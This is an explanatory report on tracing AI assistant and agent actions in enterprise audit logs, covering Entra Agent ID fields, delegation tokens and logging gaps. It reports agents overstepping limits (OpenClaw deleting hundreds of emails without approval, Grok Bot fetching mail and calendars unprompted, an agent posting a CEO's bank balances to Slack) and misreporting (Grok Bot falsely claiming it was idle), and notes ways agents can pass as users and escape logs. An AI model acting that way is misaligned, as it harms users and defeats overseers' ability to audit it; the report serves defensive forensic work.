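For Copilot and Gemini, the investigator depends on the suite's records of the assistant. A CopilotInteraction record identifies Copilot even if the network address is Dana's, but an ordinary FileAccessed event in her name may not show whether Copilot was involved.

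### An agent in the employee's own browser or mail program

A browser agent may leave no separate trace in the cloud log because it reaches the mail service through the user's browser. When Dana signs in, her browser stores a session cookie, a small piece of data that shows the service she is signed in. When the agent clicks on a message, the browser builds the request, attaches Dana's cookie and its own client description, and sends it from her network address.

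When an agent operates Outlook, its activity also looks like the user's own because the log lists Outlook as the program. Reading mail offline adds no new log entry.

Petri describes an employee who buys a small computer just for an agent and joins it to the company's tenant. The agent runs as the employee on a device the company trusts, so it passes every access check. Microsoft's Token Protection ties a token to a device, but it can't distinguish the employee from an agent running under her account on that device. The company might still notice the device, especially if she already has a work laptop and has no reason to join a second computer.

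South explains that Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let an agent prove its identity by attaching a cryptographic signature to its web requests. A mail service could then record which provider's agent had sent a request. This would work only if the agent signed its requests and the service checked and logged the signatures. An agent meant to pass as a person could leave the signature out.

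### Speed, hours and breadth of reading

If all the fields match, an investigator can look at the speed of the account's activity, the hours it took place, and the range of data read. Each of these patterns can also occur without an assistant.

| Pattern | How an assistant could cause it | How it could happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of messages in a few minutes | It summarises a folder | A new phone or laptop downloads the mailbox |
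| Access at 3 a.m. | It runs a scheduled task | A phone checks for mail, or the employee is abroad |
| Requests at exact intervals | It checks for new items | A mail program checks on a timer |
| Files from many unrelated projects | It searches everything the employee can open | The employee is preparing a handover or an audit |

For mail synchronisation, Exchange's separate labels for sync and bind access help an investigator tell a mailbox download from an assistant's reads through Graph.

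Regular timing is good evidence of software, but not of an AI assistant in particular. In *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, McAteer (2026) describes connecting Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI, to a customer-support service through his work account and having it check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. Over a full day, it would make 96 evenly spaced checks, which no person would do by hand. An ordinary mail program with the same timer would produce the same pattern.

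Activity at odd hours is just as ambiguous. Auth0 suggests that repeated token refreshes at unusual times could mean a loop, an overly broad integration or a compromised workflow.

#### Evidence from Grok Bot's background requests

*xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), a NewCore press release dated 17 November, provides some evidence on timing. Over five days, two Grok Bots on employees' accounts made 31 requests for data nobody had asked them to fetch, including mail and calendars. Some requests came while an employee's laptop was closed. NewCore could attribute the requests to the bots because its employees' agents reach their tools through a gateway, which logged and blocked the requests.

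If Dana's laptop was asleep and she wasn't using another device, she probably didn't make the request herself. SocialMag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* explains that Grok Bot's background requests came from remote servers, so closing the laptop did not stop them. Checking whether the laptop was asleep doesn't help with an agent in Dana's browser, which can work only while the laptop is awake.

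The time and number of requests would have been weaker clues. SocialMag reports that one employee's last conversation with the bot ended at 16:14 and that the next request came at 07:46 the following morning, when an employee might easily check his calendar. Together, the two bots averaged about six unprompted requests a day, so a rule for detecting bulk reading would have missed them.

NewCore sells the gateway, and its test covered only two accounts. The test didn't compare the bots' requests with employees' own activity, so its figures can't show how accurately such clues distinguish agents from people. UA.News' *Grok Bot sent 31 data access requests without user commands* reports that SpaceXAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the findings.

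A company could measure the difference by having several employees do the same tasks by hand and through an assistant. If the two sets of log entries overlap in speed and volume, the company can't reliably use those clues to tell whether an employee or an assistant did the work.

### What endpoint telemetry adds

An agent on Dana's laptop runs as a process there, so endpoint telemetry may record it even when the mail service can't identify it. Security Risk Advisors' *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) examines this with Claude Cowork and Microsoft Defender. Defender can record processes, file events and network connections.

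Defender has no field that shows whether an AI performed an action. Cowork runs under the user's security identifier, the value Windows uses to identify an account. If Cowork uses Word to edit a document, Defender records Word as the program that acted. Security Risk Advisors, a security consultancy, therefore adds up indirect clues and sorts the total into categories.

The consultancy's companion post, *The AI Attribution Problem, Now With Queries* (2026), lists the points for each clue. The table applies some of them to three invented events.

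| Clue | Cowork's own process runs | Cowork opens the contract in Word | Dana opens it in Word ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is claude.exe | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic is the program's publisher | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| The command line contains a Cowork keyword | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude used the same file within 30 minutes | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Same user and Windows session as Claude | 0 | 15 | 15 |
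| Time from a known Cowork process | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 52 |

A score of 90 or more counts as direct AI activity on the computer. Scores from 50 to 79 count as "AI-mediated", meaning another program probably acted for the AI. Lower scores indicate weak evidence or background activity.

All three results count as strong evidence that Cowork was running, although Dana opened the contract herself in the third event. If she had waited twenty minutes to open it, the event's score would drop to 45, which counts as weak evidence. If the contract were also in a folder she had given Cowork access to, the score would rise by 15 points to 60.

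Security Risk Advisors acknowledges that a person can trigger the AI-mediated category in this way and advises against alerting on it automatically. It also suggests telling investigators that "the user appears to have used Cowork" for the action. That wording is too strong for Dana's 52 points. An investigator could say only that Cowork had recently used the same file.

The scores are not probabilities, so 60 points doesn't mean a 60% chance that Cowork acted. The consultancy set the points itself and publishes no error rate. It says the false-positive rate was "ugly" before it began subtracting points for background programs such as OneDrive.

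Defender may not show what happens inside Cowork, which runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the laptop. Time matching can also be less reliable when several AI sessions run at once. The consultancy recommends reviewing the keywords every quarter because Anthropic's software changes. Other agents need their own keyword lists.

Investigators also have to match Defender's evidence with the cloud logs. If Cowork reads four emails in a browser tab, Defender may show that Cowork was active and that the browser contacted the mail service, but it probably won't identify the emails. An investigator would have to compare the times with the mailbox log.

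To detect agents in general, Petri recommends looking for browsers that run without a visible window, unexpected child processes, and local programs that contact an outside AI service. None of these searches would find Grok Bot's background requests, which came from remote servers.

Endpoint telemetry can also support Dana's account of events. If the request came from her laptop, and the laptop was fully monitored and shows no sign of an agent at 09:14, then Dana or someone else using the laptop is more likely to have made the request than an agent. The company would still need to consider agents that its searches don't detect.

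### Two incidents without an attacker

#### Summer Yue's deleted email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her telling it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to her Mac mini and ended the processes.

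Yue said the workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a session to stay within the model's limits. She said the agent lost her instruction during this step.

If the same thing happened in Dana's mailbox, the log could show hundreds of deletions by her account from a computer she normally uses. An investigator looking into the leaked contract terms might suspect her of destroying evidence. Her instruction not to delete anything would be in the original conversation, but a compacted version might omit it.

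A user's own activity can also be mistaken for the assistant's. Security Risk Advisors warns that an employee could delete a database and blame the AI. Companies can avoid responsibility in a similar way. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on a discussion of Yue's case at Mobile World Congress. The researcher Kate Crawford used "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming an algorithm when something goes wrong, and she called for an audit of an agent's whole chain of actions.

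Four days before Yue's post, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommended running the agent only on an isolated machine, with dedicated credentials and non-sensitive data. Dedicated credentials could also help an investigator separate the agent's actions from the user's.

#### Shane Mac's bank balances

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, gave a Grok Bot read-only access to his personal bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. The report appeared in a company Slack channel, where colleagues could see his balances and expenses. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac as saying that the agent had posted it "As me."

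At least one colleague, the head of product, thought Mac had meant to share the company's bank balance, according to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider article. Colleagues reading the channel saw Mac's name on the post, though Slack's logs might still have identified the application behind it.

The accounts differ on how it happened. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement*, a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with Mac, attributes the mistake to chat groups with similar names. Heaton says the groups were "My Personal Exec Team", a private group for Mac's agents, and "Exec-team", the company channel. He adds that all of Mac's agents shared the same connections, so the finance agent could reach Slack.

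Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack*, relaying the German technology site t3n, describes two agents instead. The finance agent had no access to Slack but could communicate with a second agent that did, and the second agent selected the executive channel as a sensible place for the report. The Slack post could look the same in both versions, so an investigator would need to know which agent called Slack and what the agents had sent each other.

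Asking the agent is not a reliable way to find out who acted. Mac's agent accepted the blame, as OpenClaw did with Yue, but Grok Bot gave a false answer in NewCore's test. Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack* reports that the bot claimed to have been idle overnight, although the gateway had logged its requests. According to SocialMag, NewCore says the background checks were probably missing from the history the model could consult. The bot could therefore have answered wrongly without intending to deceive.

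## What changes when an agent has its own identity?

When an agent has its own identity, a log entry can record both the agent and the person it worked for. For example, if each of Shane Mac's agents had used a separate identity in Slack, the log could have shown which one posted his bank balances. The agent must use its own identity for the request, and the service must record that identity. Even then, the entry doesn't show whether the person wanted the action.

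### Two names in one token

RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the assistant's token makes the assistant look like Dana. With delegation, the token names Dana and identifies the assistant acting for her. The standard defines the "act" (short for "actor") claim to identify the assistant, where a claim is a single piece of information in a token.

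After decoding, an invented token for Dana's request might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.example.com",
  "aud":   "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp":   1791194700,
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "sub":   "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The first `sub` (subject) is Dana, whose mail the agent is requesting access to. The `sub` inside `act` is the agent. The `iss` claim identifies the service that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The token expires at the time given in `exp`, 10:05 UTC on 5 October 2026.

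The mail service can log both names, but the token doesn't require it to. If the service logged only the subject, the entry would still look like Dana's own activity.

An outside assistant's application ID can already distinguish it from Dana, but that ID may cover a whole product. If Dana used the same product to run one agent for invoices and another for travel, both could appear under one ID. Giving each agent its own identity would distinguish them, and an extra label could mark them as agents rather than ordinary programs.

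### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft's version of this idea is Entra Agent ID, which was generally available by June 2026. Microsoft describes three main parts, shown here with invented examples.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity blueprint | Serves as a template for agents and holds their credentials | Finance agents |
| Agent identity | Identifies one agent when it accesses data | Invoice agent |
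| Agent's user account | Gives one agent a mailbox, calendar or Teams presence, if it needs them | invoice-agent@example.com |

The agent identity has no password or certificate. The blueprint signs in with its own credential and gets a token for the agent, so one credential can serve many agents.

An agent with its own identity can work in three ways. An assistive agent acts for a signed-in user with delegated permissions, through the on-behalf-of flow. An autonomous agent uses its own permissions. An agent can also act through its own user account, as a colleague would.

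Entra's documented tokens put the subject in `oid` and the agent in `appid` or `azp`, depending on the token version. They don't use the `act` claim.

| How the agent works | Subject | Actor | Does the token name Dana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Dana | Dana | Invoice agent | Yes |
| On its own | Invoice agent | Invoice agent | No |
| Through its user account | The agent's user account | Invoice agent | No |

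Another claim, `xms_act_fct`, contains 11 if the actor is an agent identity. It can hold several numbers (Microsoft's sample token has "3 9 11"), so a program that checks whether the whole value equals 11 would miss the agent. The `xms_par_app_azp` claim identifies the blueprint. Microsoft advises services to log it but not to base access decisions on it, because that could let in every agent made from the same blueprint.

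#### Sponsors and requesters

Entra also lets a company name a sponsor for each agent, a person who is accountable for it and decides whether to keep it. The sponsor may not be involved in a particular request. If Dana asks the invoice agent to email Priya, the sponsor could be a finance director who never hears about the request.

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, which sells identity software, 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The figure reflects respondents' beliefs about their systems, not a test of their logs, and Strata benefits if companies see a problem. If respondents understood "sponsor" as Microsoft does, the share that could identify the person behind each request might be lower.

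### New fields in the logs

*Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber's series for the security company Red Canary, includes full records for each of the three ways of working. Graeber staged the activity in a test tenant in May 2026, when he still described Agent ID as a preview. The sign-in records differed as follows.

| How the agent worked | Sign-in log | agentType | agentSubjectType |
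|---|---|---|---|
| For a user | Non-interactive user | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |
| On its own | Service principal | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |
| Through its user account | Non-interactive user | agenticAppInstance | agentIDuser |

An agent identity is a special kind of service principal, which is Entra's record of an application in a tenant. The value "agenticAppInstance" means the actor is an agent identity.

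The agentSubjectType field is easy to misread. "notAgentic" makes sense when the subject is a person, but Graeber's autonomous agent had the same value. A rule that treated "notAgentic" as "no agent involved" would miss two of the three cases. An analyst who combines the logs also needs to keep the original log's name with each record, because the two agent fields alone don't distinguish an autonomous agent from one working for Dana.

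#### Audit records

Entra's audit log covers changes to the tenant, such as new accounts and permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, the log's agentType field shows whether an agent made a change or was the target of one, and the blueprintId field links the agent to its blueprint. The version of that documentation for Azure in China listed the same fields in September 2026.

Graeber got a different result in his autonomous agent investigation, in which an agent called Agent001 added a new secret to a blueprint. The audit record labelled both the agent and the blueprint "notAgentic" and left the agent's blueprint ID empty, although the sign-in log correctly identified Agent001 as an agent.

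Microsoft may have fixed this since the preview, but its FAQ still stated as of June 2026 that audit logs did not distinguish agents by default. A company can test this by having an agent make a harmless change and checking whether the resulting record identifies it as an agent. Until that test succeeds, an investigator should treat "notAgentic" in the audit log as inconclusive and look up the account ID through Microsoft Graph, which returns the account type.

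That lookup may fail if the agent no longer exists. Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a preview policy that deletes agents after 455 days of inactivity. A company that keeps a dated list of its agents' IDs can still interpret older records.

#### Mail and Teams records

The mail and Teams logs also differed in Graeber's tests. When an agent sent an email for a user, the mail log included the IDs of both the agent and its blueprint. When Graeber had an agent send a Teams message through its own user account, Teams showed the recipient that an agent had sent it, but the log did not identify the sender as an agent. The account had the same UserType value, 0, as the human user who reported the message. An investigator with only the Teams log would have had no firm evidence that the account, "MrRoboto4", belonged to an agent.

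### Why older monitoring misses agents

Many companies already collect Entra sign-in logs, but their monitoring rules may cover only some of those logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that rules limited to interactive users or older service principal types will miss agents.

Suppose Dana's company raises an alert when someone signs in from a new country. If the rule checks only the interactive sign-in log, it will miss sign-ins by an agent's user account, because that account has no credentials and never signs in interactively. It will also miss sign-ins by an autonomous agent, which are recorded in the service principal log.

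Adding the missing log to the rule may not be enough. In *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, Marcel_Graewer (2026) points out that Entra doesn't send service principal sign-ins to a company's log workspace by default. The rule could then run without errors on an empty table.

A rule that reads every service principal sign-in should still include autonomous agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) notes that their sign-in and activity records have the same format as those of other service principals. The rule could, for example, raise an alert when an agent connects from a new address, but the analyst would need agentType to know it was an agent.

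Microsoft's monitoring guide also uses labels that don't match Graeber's records. It lists agent identities under the agentType "agent ID user" and agents' user accounts under "agent user". In Graeber's records, agentType was "agenticAppInstance" in both cases, and only agentSubjectType identified the user account. A company should therefore copy the values from its own test records rather than from the guide.

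Scripts that download audit records through Microsoft Graph also need to include the header `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members` in their requests. Without it, Graph doesn't return the values for agents' user accounts or blueprint principals (the records of blueprints in a tenant).

A company also can't assume that Microsoft's own risk detection will fill these gaps. Marcel_Graewer wrote in June 2026 that Identity Protection learns an agent's normal behaviour and flags anomalies automatically, but in July Datadog Security Labs quoted a Microsoft page that described all risk detections for agents as offline. Microsoft's page is better evidence of the feature's status at that time, though a company should check whether this has since changed.

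### Red Canary's suspicious invoice email

Graeber's investigation of an assistive agent shows how to use the new fields. On 8 May 2026, an email with the subject "Here is your invoice" went from a user's account to an outside address. Graeber needed three logs to find out what had sent it, from where, and on whose authority.

| Log | What it contributed | How Graeber matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail log | User, recipient, subject, agent ID and blueprint ID | Starting point |
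| Graph activity log | The exact request and the address it came from | Token and request identifiers |
| Non-interactive sign-in log | The agent's name and evidence that it acted for the user | Token identifier |

#### The mail log

The unified audit log contained a Send event at 15:27:05 UTC. Its UserId was the user's email address, and its AgentId was a string beginning "8cd0a10f".

The network address in the event, 40.126.23.26, belonged to Microsoft, so it didn't show where the request had started. The record also had SaveToSentItems set to "false", which means the user's Sent Items folder probably had no copy of the email.

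#### The Graph activity log

Graeber used two identifiers to find the matching Graph request. The mail log's UniqueTokenId matched SignInActivityId in the Graph log, and both logs contained the same ClientRequestId. The request identifier narrowed the match to this email, because the token identifier alone could have matched everything Agent001 did with that token.

The Graph record gave a different network address, 51.3.97.221, which Graeber treats as the true source. If he had relied on the mail log, he might have spent time investigating a Microsoft server. The record also listed the token's scopes, including Mail.Send.

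The request address ended in `/microsoft.graph.sendMail`. A search for addresses ending in `/sendMail` would have missed it because "sendMail" follows a full stop instead of a slash. Searching for "sendMail" without the slash finds both forms.

#### The sign-in log

The token identifier also matched a non-interactive sign-in that listed the agent as Agent001 and the user as Matt Graeber. Its agentType was "agenticAppInstance" and its agentSubjectType was "notAgentic". Graeber inferred from these values in a user sign-in log that the agent had used the on-behalf-of flow. Microsoft provides no field that directly records the flow, so his inference depends on a comparison with the other two ways an agent can work. The inference is reasonable, but a company should repeat the comparison in its own tenant.

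The sign-in happened at 15:26:45, 20 seconds before the email, according to its CreatedDateTime field. But its TimeGenerated field was 15:28:55, almost two minutes after the email. An analyst who sorted the records by TimeGenerated might think that Agent001 had sent the email before receiving permission.

The mail log also gave the token's issue time as 15:21:45, five minutes before the sign-in. Graeber's other two investigations had the same gap of about five minutes, so it is safer to match the records by token identifier than by time.

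#### The approval and the remaining questions

Entra's audit log also recorded that at 15:06:23 the user had approved the `access_agent` scope for Agent001's blueprint, which allowed the blueprint's agents to work on behalf of users. The record's ConsentType was "AllPrincipals", Microsoft's term for a grant that covers every user in the tenant. A grant like this in Dana's company could let an agent act for her even if the log contained no approval in her name.

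The four records establish which agent identity sent the email and whose account it used. Without the prompt, they can't show whether the user had asked for the email.

The sign-in log also records the user's authentication as "Previously satisfied", so he may not have been at his computer. Graeber doesn't include the original interactive sign-in, which could have shown when and where the user last signed in himself.

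The Graph and sign-in records describe the program as PowerShell, a scripting tool, which suggests that Graeber used a script to simulate the agent. The logs still named Agent001, so an agent identity shows which credentials a program used, but not whether a language model chose the action.

### When a separate identity doesn't help

#### Unregistered agents

An agent needs an Agent ID before Entra can label it. Marcel_Graewer calls agents that run as ordinary service principals "classic agents", including older Copilot Studio agents and scripts that companies wrote themselves. Entra's agent list marks them "Has Agent ID: No".

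Their number should fall. Microsoft began automatically migrating Copilot Studio agents in September 2026, according to a notice that Entradiff reproduces. An investigator looking at events from around that time should check whether an agent's ID changed during the migration. The notice doesn't cover companies' own scripts or agents that employees install without telling anyone.

#### Agents in a user's session

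Registering a browser agent in Entra wouldn't help to identify its actions unless the agent also stopped using Dana's signed-in session.

Microsoft says an agent identity can't use Entra's sign-in pages or single sign-on for web apps, and recommends web APIs instead. An agent that needs a website without a suitable API may still have to use Dana's session.

#### Shared identities

If employees share an autonomous agent, its tokens don't identify the person who made each request. The company could run the agent in assistive mode whenever a person makes a request, so that each token identifies that person. Assistive mode would also limit the agent to what that person may open.

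Blueprint IDs are even less specific. Microsoft allows an outside management platform that uses application permissions to create up to 250 agent identities from one blueprint. A company that logs only the blueprint ID may therefore be unable to tell hundreds of agents apart.

#### Stolen blueprint credentials

An intruder with a blueprint's credential can act as any of its agents. The new secret in Graeber's autonomous test was dangerous because anyone who knew it could have made requests in the name of an agent that wasn't running.

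That event was also harder to trace than the email. The audit record had no network address and no identifier that matched the other logs. Graeber had to use the agent's ID and the time to find the Graph request, made 59 seconds earlier. In a busy tenant, several requests could match that ID and approximate time.

If a vendor owns the blueprint, the blueprint's credentials don't appear in the customer's tenant. According to Datadog Security Labs, the customer's sign-in logs show whether the blueprint has signed in with a secret, but the customer can't detect a secret that an intruder has added and not yet used.

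#### Chains of agents

Suppose Dana asks the invoice agent to compare the documents, and it passes the contract to a specialist contract agent. RFC 8693 can represent both agents by putting one `act` claim inside another:

```
"sub": "dana@example.com",
"act": {
  "sub": "contract-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the contract agent, which makes the current request, and the inner actor is the invoice agent, which acted before it. Under the standard, a service may use the subject and the current actor to decide on access, but earlier actors are only for information. An investigator could still use them to trace how Dana's request reached the contract agent.

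Entra's documented claims identify the subject, the current agent and its blueprint, but none identifies an earlier agent. The file log might therefore include Dana and the contract agent but not the invoice agent. A delegation identifier, a value attached to every action under one grant of authority, could connect the steps if each service recorded it.

Even nested claims would fail if the invoice agent sent the contract agent a message and the contract agent used its own permissions, because the new token would have no connection to Dana. The German account of Shane Mac's case describes a similar handover.

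### Standards work in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is working on some of these problems. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft by employees of AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, proposes using existing standards for agents instead of inventing new protocols. By 9 September, an IETF working group on software identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, not that it has approved it as a standard.

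The OAuth working group may also take on delegation to agents. *WG Review* (2026), a notice from the IESG, which manages the IETF's standards process, contains a draft charter from May. Under the draft, the group would develop ways to authorise agents that act for users, including agents that work across several organisations. The IESG invited comments before any decision on the charter.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses chains of agents more directly. The July draft combines several OAuth extensions to cover delegation through more than one agent and evidence of the user's consent. That evidence could help an investigator establish what Dana had approved, which an `act` claim alone doesn't show. But the draft is still a proposal, and services would have to adopt it and log the new information before investigators could use it.

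In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents and asked for public comments. The paper is an early step towards guidance, so it does not specify a log format that companies could require from their vendors.

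## Where are the records incomplete, and how can an organisation find out?

Records of what AI assistants do are incomplete in both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, often for ordinary reasons such as a setting that nobody turned on. Vendors document many of these gaps, but they can't document a fault they haven't noticed. To find such faults, an organisation has to run a coverage test, which means performing known actions and checking that each expected audit record appears.

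### Six causes of a missing record

Dana's assistant may have opened the supplier's contract even if an investigator finds no record of it. What the investigator can do next depends on why there is no record.

| Cause | Example | What the investigator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The service never generates the event | Copilot in a Teams meeting with transcripts off | Look for indirect evidence in other logs |
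| A field is empty or wrong | A Copilot record without the file's name | Match the record with another log |
| The feature is off or unlicensed | The Graph activity log, left at its default | Turn it on for future events |
| The record arrives late | An API call in Google's OAuth log | Search again later |
| The record has expired | A two-month-old sign-in in Entra | Look for an exported copy |
| The activity happened outside the logged system | An agent reading mail already stored on a laptop | Examine the laptop |

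#### Events that the service never generates

Coverage can differ between similar products. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* describes tests of how Microsoft 365 logs administrators' changes to agents. The log included changes to agents built in Copilot Studio, but not to Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even when the administrator blocked them. It also omitted actions on individual third-party agents, although it recorded a change that disabled such agents for the whole tenant.

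Coverage also depends on when logging began. In September 2025, Google announced a log event for Gemini reading Gmail messages, so an investigator looking into the summer of 2025 shouldn't expect to find that event.

#### Empty and incorrect fields

Some fields are empty by design. The Messages field in Copilot's records includes a Size value, for example, which Microsoft describes as currently unused.

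An incorrect value is harder to notice. PUPUWEB (2025) reposted a Microsoft notice about deploying a default data-loss-prevention policy for Copilot. The audit record listed a Microsoft email address as the user instead of "Microsoft Corporation", so an administrator could have mistaken an automatic change for one person's work. Microsoft planned to fix this in the second half of January 2026.

#### Features that are off or unlicensed

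Microsoft's *Search the audit log* explains how to check whether auditing is on. An administrator runs Get-AdminAuditLogConfig in Exchange Online PowerShell and looks for "True" beside UnifiedAuditLogIngestionEnabled. The same command exists in Security & Compliance PowerShell, but the value there is always "False", so an administrator who runs it there could wrongly report that auditing is off.

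Buying a licence after an incident rarely helps. Microsoft warns that after a company upgrades to Entra P1 or P2, it takes about 24 hours for all the premium reports to contain data. Many of the features keep data only from then on.

#### Records that arrive late

Records from core services such as Exchange and SharePoint typically become searchable 60 to 90 minutes after the event, though a Microsoft training page gives a range of 30 minutes to 24 hours. Microsoft doesn't guarantee a specific time. It published a table of expected delays until April 2022, when it replaced the table with a statement saying so, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*. Waiting 24 hours is therefore a sensible rule, but a record could still arrive later.

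### Searches that miss existing records

Sometimes a search fails to return a record that exists. In Microsoft's audit search, a misspelt operation name returns no results, and the default date range covers only the last seven days. A keyword search covers only certain indexed fields, so it can miss a word that appears elsewhere in the record. An administrator whose role covers only one part of the company sees only that part's records. Searches of Google's Gemini log also depend on the company's edition and the administrator's privileges.

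A search can also omit records without warning. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reports that in 2023, Microsoft changed the Search-UnifiedAuditLog command so that it returned only 120 records unless the administrator added a particular parameter. Companies that used scripts to copy records into a SIEM could have had large gaps in their archives from August 2023, and those gaps may remain. The article is too old to show how the command works now.

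Slow searches can also cause confusion. One Topedia search covering 90 days took 7 minutes on one day and 3 hours and 20 minutes on another. An investigator should check that a search has finished before relying on an empty result.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault of 2025

Until August 2025, Copilot could sometimes read a file without the file's name appearing in the audit record. Zack Korman, who wrote Pistachio's post on the fault, noticed it in early July and reported it to Microsoft. *AI assistant*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes the disagreement that followed over telling customers.

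Microsoft began reproducing the fault within three days and had apparently started deploying a fix by 10 July, without telling Korman. On 2 August, it told him that it would release an update on 17 August and that he could publish a day later. Korman asked for a CVE, a public identifier for a security vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it doesn't generally issue one for a cloud product when customers don't need to take any action.

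Korman objected that Microsoft had promised the opposite a year earlier. Microsoft explained that the promise covered only critical vulnerabilities and that it had rated this one "important". On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to notify customers either.

Customers needed to know that their older records might be incomplete, even though Microsoft was right that they didn't need to install anything. For example, a company that had cleared an employee in June because no Copilot record listed a particular file might have wanted to review that decision.

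The length of the gap is uncertain. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* dates the incident to 4 July and the fix to 17 August, about six weeks later. However, heise reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, pointed out errors in the logging of Copilot's file access at a security conference in August 2024. If he was describing the same fault, it lasted at least a year.

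Most public information about the dispute comes from Korman. The database lists his post as its only report and repeats his claims with words such as "reportedly". Office 365 for IT Pros provides independent evidence for the fix, but from only one test.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) classifies the fault as an AI incident and notes that no direct harm was reported. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a company would have needed the missing file names to discover some kinds of harm.

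### The missing Copilot Studio events

A logging fault can also return after the vendor has fixed it. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes four administrative events that Microsoft documented but didn't log. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells security monitoring, including detection rules for these events.

| Event | Change it should record | Datadog's October 2025 retest | Later tests |
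|---|---|---|---|
| BotUpdateOperation-BotPublish | Someone publishes a version of an agent | Logged | No further problem reported |
| BotUpdateOperation-BotShare | Someone shares an agent | Logged | No further problem reported |
| BotUpdateOperation-BotAuthUpdate | Someone changes an agent's authentication settings | Logged | Unreliable |
| BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate | Someone changes the settings for App Insights, which can log an agent's conversations | Logged | Unreliable |

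The events were missing from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. Datadog reported the fault on 2 September, and Microsoft confirmed on 15 September that it could reproduce the problem. Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it by 5 October.

On 13 November, Datadog reported that two of the four events had again stopped appearing. In December, Microsoft said another fix was in development and should be ready by 15 January. On 16 January, Datadog found that one of the two events now appeared sometimes. Microsoft asked for more test data, then said on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem.

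Both companies could be right. Datadog followed the same procedure as before, but an intermittent fault might affect only certain tenants or occur only at certain times. Knowles doesn't say how many attempts were made or what share failed, so readers can't tell from her post how often another company would lose these events.

An investigator can use other records to find out who was working in Copilot Studio during the affected weeks. Knowles suggests searching for sign-ins to it, agents that someone created or deleted, and related entries in the Graph activity log. These can narrow the list of people to interview, but they don't show which settings someone changed.

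### A coverage test

Datadog found the fault by comparing Microsoft's documentation with the log. Knowles created a new agent, changed its settings, published it and shared it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two types of event related to Copilot Studio, and no more appeared within 24 hours.

Any company can use the same method with test accounts and harmless data:

1. **List the expected events.** Copy their exact names from the vendor's documentation, along with the fields an investigator would need.
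2. **Perform each action.** Write down the time in UTC, the account and the item.
3. **Wait 24 hours.**
4. **Compare.** Search for each event and check its fields.
5. **Repeat.** Run the test again after product or licence changes.

Suppose Dana's company tests ten actions and gets these invented results.

| Action | Expected event | Event found? | Needed fields correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot summarises a test email | CopilotInteraction | Yes | Yes |
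| Copilot summarises a test file | CopilotInteraction | Yes | No, the file is missing |
| An outside assistant opens a test email | MailItemsAccessed | Yes | Yes |
| An outside assistant sends a test email | Send | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator creates an agent | BotCreate | Yes | Yes |
| The administrator publishes it | BotUpdateOperation-BotPublish | Yes | Yes |
| The administrator shares it | BotUpdateOperation-BotShare | Yes | Yes |
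| The administrator changes its authentication | BotUpdateOperation-BotAuthUpdate | No | No |
| The administrator changes its App Insights settings | BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate | No | No |
| The administrator deletes it | BotDelete | Yes | Yes |

The company can calculate two percentages:

event coverage = events found ÷ actions performed = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%

complete coverage = events with correct fields ÷ actions performed = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

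A test that only counted events would have missed the 2025 Copilot fault, because Copilot still wrote a record. Checking the fields in each record takes more work but reveals this kind of gap.

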